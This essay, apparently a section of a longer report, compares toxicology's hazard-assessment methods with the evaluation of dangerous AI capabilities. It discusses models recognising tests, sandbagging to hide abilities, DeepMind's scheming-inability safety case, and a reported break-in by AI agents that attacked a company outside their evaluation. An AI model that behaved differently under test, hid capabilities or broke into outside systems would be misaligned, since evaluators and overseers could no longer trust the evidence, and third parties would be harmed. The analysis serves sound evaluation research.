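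Its reliability depended heavily on which evidence the judges saw. When they judged the same evidence twice, 27 of 30 results matched, but only 11 of 22 matched when Naik and colleagues changed the evidence shown to them. The trichloroethylene assessors, who had used different sets of studies, had the same difficulty.

Naik and colleagues admit that they revised the rules after seeing the first results and that nobody has yet validated the levels. The final number of stripes also combines the two scales again, because weak evidence reduces a feature's contribution to the score. An agent with one stripe could be badly built, or well built but poorly tested, and readers can tell which only from the detailed record.

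To apply these rules to dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to reverse them, so that a model kept a high provisional rating until good tests justified a lower one. Giving a low level when evidence is missing is cautious in AgentStripes because it measures something desirable, but it would be reckless when rating a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

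## Where does the comparison between chemicals and AI models fail?

Keeping a provisional rating until good tests justify changing it works only if the product still exists when the tests are finished. A benzene study from the 1970s still applies because the chemical has not changed, but the only randomised trial of laboratory work with AI used models that their developers had replaced by the time the results appeared.

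### Inferring one hazard from another

Toxicologists use *read-across* to predict the effects of a poorly studied substance, the target, from data on similar, better-studied substances, the sources. In 2015, for example, EFSA used this method to set a safe daily intake for chlorate, which contaminates food and drinking water. It had human evidence on perchlorate, a closely related chemical that also stops the thyroid from taking up iodine. Rat studies suggested that chlorate was about a tenth as potent, so EFSA set chlorate's limit ten times as high as perchlorate's.

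In July 2025, EFSA adopted a general six-step procedure for such inferences, set out in *Guidance on the use of read-across for chemical safety assessment* (Bennekou, Allende and colleagues, 2025). The last column of the table applies the steps to a new AI model, with the developer's earlier models as sources.

| Step | Chemical | New AI model |
|---|---|---|
| State the problem | Which effect lacks data, and how much uncertainty is tolerable | Which capability threshold, and how much uncertainty is tolerable |
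| Describe the target | Its structure, and what the body does with it | Its training, tools and benchmark scores |
| Find sources | Similar substances with good data | Earlier models with full test results |
| Evaluate the sources | Whether any difference could change the toxicity | Whether any change in training could add a capability |
| Fill the gap | Use the most toxic source, the closest one or a trend | Use the most capable source, the closest one or a trend |
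| Assess the uncertainty | If it is still too high, test the target | If it is still too high, run the full tests |

The steps of read-across transfer easily to AI models, but the inference is weaker. Read-across is less uncertain when the target lies between its sources, as when a molecule's carbon chain is longer than one tested relative's and shorter than another's. A new flagship model is usually more capable than all the developer's earlier models, so it falls outside the range of its sources.

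Bennekou and colleagues also warn of *activity cliffs*, where a small change in a molecule greatly changes its effects. Chemists can spot many of these because they know which structures tend to be toxic. A developer has a complete copy of its model but can't yet tell what the model can do by inspecting it. Astra solved about two and a half times as many of Irregular's cyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, a jump that a developer would have had trouble predicting.

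Bennekou and colleagues generally accept a weaker argument for the presence of a hazard than for its absence, because a mistaken warning errs on the side of caution. This rule suits AI fairly well. If a model has reached a capability threshold, a more capable successor has probably reached it too, so the developer can apply the same safeguards without waiting for new tests.

Google DeepMind also treats one model's test results as evidence that later models lack a dangerous capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the rule in the company's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an "alert threshold", DeepMind assumes that models built before the next regular round of tests won't reach the dangerous level. That is reasonable only if the gap between the two levels is larger than any jump in capability between rounds. A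 developer can estimate the size of the next jump from earlier ones, but that estimate would be wrong at an activity cliff, where a small change has a large effect.

So read-across only partly solves the problem that models are replaced quickly. A warning about one model can be applied to the next, but a finding of no danger generally needs fresh tests. EFSA is similarly strict with chemicals, since a company can't currently use read-across in place of a study that the law requires.

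It is also unclear how often read-across gives the right answer. Hartung and Rovida report in *Mechanistic read-across comes of age* that officials applying EU chemicals law accept it markedly more often when companies meet the criteria in ECHA's own framework. (They helped to develop another of the frameworks they compare.) But acceptance shows only that a company has satisfied the officials. AI developers could check their own inferences better by predicting each past model's test results from its predecessor's, then comparing the predictions with the actual results.

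### How hard to push

A model's test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get its best performance. Deciding how much effort to make is similar to deciding what dose to give laboratory animals, which toxicologists have argued about for decades.

In a standard cancer study, the highest dose is close to the *maximum tolerated dose*, roughly the most an animal can take for much of its life without suffering or dying early from anything except cancer. The high dose compensates for the small number of animals. Suppose 2% of untreated rats develop a certain tumour, and a chemical raises this to 22% at the top dose. A study with 50 rats in each group would probably detect the increase. At a tenth of the dose, the rate would be 4% if the increase is proportional to the dose. Researchers would need about 1,140 rats in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that smaller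 increase.

Ames and Gold (1990) argued in *Chemical carcinogenesis* that such high doses can themselves cause cancer. A toxic dose kills cells, and the surviving cells divide to replace them. Dividing cells are more likely to mutate, so a test animal may develop tumours it would not get at a lower dose. They pointed out that about half of the chemicals tested, natural or synthetic, caused cancer in rodents. Ames, Swirsky Gold and Shigenaga (1996) again called chronic cell division the likely main reason for so many positive results.

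The figure of one half is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers have tended to test chemicals they already suspected. Some direct evidence also suggests that cell damage isn't a complete explanation. The National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) discusses an analysis of US government rodent studies. Most of the chemicals that caused cancer did so in damaged organs, but many also damaged other organs without causing tumours there, and some caused tumours where there was no visible damage. Toxicity may therefore contribute to many of these cancers, but a toxic dose doesn't reliably produce one.

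The Council's 17-member committee could not agree on what to do. The majority wanted to keep the maximum tolerated dose, add lower doses, and follow any positive result with studies of how the tumours arose. To reduce false alarms, six members wanted experts to choose the top dose after shorter studies of the chemical's toxic effects, picking the highest one likely to give results relevant to people. The majority replied that lowering the top dose would also miss more real carcinogens, and nobody had worked out how many.

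For AI, the majority's position means testing a model without safeguards and at full effort, then investigating how much of that performance a real attacker could get. The minority's position means limiting testers to the skills, tools and money an attacker is likely to have. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at full effort and 1% at modest effort, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97% at full effort and only 10% at modest effort.

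The majority's position is stronger for AI than it was for chemicals. A high dose can cause a tumour through a process that doesn't happen at low doses, so the result may be an artefact. But if a model breaks into a hardened system at full effort, it can do so under those conditions. Artefacts are still possible, for example if an expert gives the model a crucial hint or the answer was in its training data. Otherwise the minority's objection is mostly about risk, because it concerns how many people could reproduce the conditions.

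According to the National Research Council, toxicology assessors can call a negative animal study inadequate if even the highest dose had no adverse effect of any kind, because the dose may have been too low to reveal a carcinogen. Similarly, a model's failure should count as missing evidence about its capability if the model refused the task or had only basic tools.

Toxicology's procedure settles how to treat a weak test, but it doesn't define a strong one. In animal studies, the animals' health limits the dose, whereas efforts to elicit a model's capabilities have no known limit. Testers can always add computing time, better tools or more helper agents, and an outsider may find a more effective method after the model is released.

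### When a model recognises the test

A chemical can't act differently because someone is studying it, but an AI model may. Rats may react to handling, and patients may feel better because they expect to, but researchers can deal with both by treating a comparison group the same way and hiding who got the real substance. A comparison group doesn't help when the model being tested responds to the test itself.

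*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the purpose was to get something useful done or to measure performance. The model's score for a record was the share of its answers that pointed to a test.

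AUROC, which works like the C index in the studies of GRADE, here measures how well a model tells test records from real ones. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The newest model scored highest for each of these developers, though Anthropic's oldest was also its smallest, so size may explain part of the rise in Anthropic's scores. Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The study didn't include Astra. If the trend has continued, the models developers are judging now recognise tests more often than those in the study did.

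The small differences between models are not very reliable. Li and colleagues found that the choice of questions could change a score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models. The scores also depended on which AI system had produced the record of real use, because all the models they checked rated Claude's records as more like real use than those of other systems.

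These measurements also show what models can do when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, assuming that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Some evidence of unprompted awareness comes from Anthropic's finding, cited by Li and colleagues, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Models that don't write out their reasoning hardly ever mention being tested, but they may still notice it.

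Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity associated with this awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. For capability tests, the main worry is sandbagging. This mostly threatens negative findings, since a model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks. (It could still cheat, for instance by finding the answers to a test it recognises.)

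Toxicology has no procedure for a test subject that detects the test and behaves differently because of it. The closest precedent is from car regulation. In 2015 US officials revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly build tests from records of real use, for example by removing the last reply from a real conversation and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that traces of the system that produced the original conversation remained even when they replaced the last nine messages.

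### Harm that depends on other people

Assessors can survey what people eat to estimate the risk from a pesticide, because people who buy apples aren't trying to get the largest possible dose. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model will look for the version with the weakest safeguards and keep rephrasing a request until it works. A model's average behaviour with ordinary users is therefore weak evidence about the risk from that person.

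A model's hazard is also less stable than a chemical's. Both depend on circumstances, but a chemical can enter the body in only a few ways. A model's abilities depend on its tools, its memory and the software around it, which other people can improve after release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the model or also its tools and protections. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

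The EPA can limit a cancer descriptor to one route of exposure or a range of doses. A developer could likewise publish separate conclusions for different conditions of use. One would cover the model with the best available tools and no safeguards, which would be close to a statement of hazard. Another would cover the product customers will use, which would be close to a statement of risk. But the hazard conclusion would need revising whenever someone built better tools, even if the model stayed the same.

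Chemical law also deals with intentional misuse separately from health hazards. IARC puts hydrogen peroxide, an ingredient of hair bleach, in Group 3, while EU law generally stops the public from buying concentrated solutions because people can use them to make explosives. Legislators could identify that danger from past attacks. This approach works for AI misuse that has already happened, such as fraud, but legislators can't use it to identify a capability that no attacker has had before.

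### Incidents without a denominator

A few cases are sometimes enough to establish a hazard. In 1974 doctors noticed that several workers at one plastics factory in Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma, an extremely rare liver cancer. All had worked with vinyl chloride. Because the cancer almost never occurs otherwise, even a few deaths were strong evidence that vinyl chloride caused it, and larger studies later confirmed the link.

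The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is useful for the same reason. One well-documented case shows that those AI agents, with those tools, could enter another company's systems, and it is more direct evidence than any benchmark. An incident can also reveal something that a test's designers didn't think of. In this case, the agents attacked a company outside the evaluation they were running.

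A reported break-in by an AI agent can't show how often such break-ins happen. Suppose a developer had seen one across 100,000 comparable runs. The best estimate of the rate would be 1 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 4 million to 1 in 18,000. Without the number of runs, nobody can calculate even that wide range. Epidemiologists know roughly how many people worked in a factory and for how long, but developers seldom publish equivalent figures. The known incidents are also only those that someone detected, so they may underrepresent the agents best at avoiding notice.

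The break-in also doesn't show what a different model would do, or whether any model could cause severe harm as OpenAI's framework defines it. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too, for the same reason as a run of failed tests. After 10 million tasks without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10 million.

Drug regulation offers a partial remedy. Companies must report serious side effects after a drug goes on sale, and regulators can compare the reports with sales to estimate roughly how often those effects occur. Similar reports on AI, together with the number of runs and the safeguards in place, would make smaller incidents much more informative. They wouldn't do for AI catastrophes what epidemiology does for chemical hazards, because it would be unacceptable to wait for even one catastrophe to happen.

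### Years and weeks

Even where a procedure from toxicology would answer the question, it may take too long.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| IARC on aspartame, from an advisory group's recommendation (2019) to the full volume (2024) | About 5 years |
| Dosing in a standard rat or mouse cancer study | 2 years |
| IARC on smoked cannabis, from naming it for review to announcing the category | 13 months |
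| External review of DeepMind's safety case | 3 months, part-time |
| Laboratory work in the randomised trial of AI help | 8 weeks |
| OpenAI on Astra, from "cannot rule out" to the start of release | 27 days |

IARC's full process is too slow for judging a single AI model. EFSA was also slow to produce its new guidance on read-across, which it adopted almost seven years after identifying the need for it in September 2018.

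But the judging is fairly quick. An IARC working group meets for about eight days, and most of the remaining time is spent choosing agents, recruiting experts, gathering studies and preparing the text. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could have finished in about three weeks of full-time work if they had already had the access and known the method.

Medical panels have shown that advance preparation helps. During the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization kept a "living" guideline on treatments and revised its recommendations as new trial results came out, without having to set up a new process for each drug. A standing panel for AI could work in a similar way, with the questions and grading rules settled before there is a model to assess.

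Preparation does less to speed up the evidence. Developers can finish a set of benchmarks sooner by running more computers, but they can't make the cells in an uplift trial grow faster. Unless developers wait for the results, the slowest and most relevant studies will therefore usually concern an earlier model, and assessors will have to read across from it to the new one. Pesticide companies have to wait because the law requires the main safety studies before approval, whereas AI developers mostly set their own deadlines.
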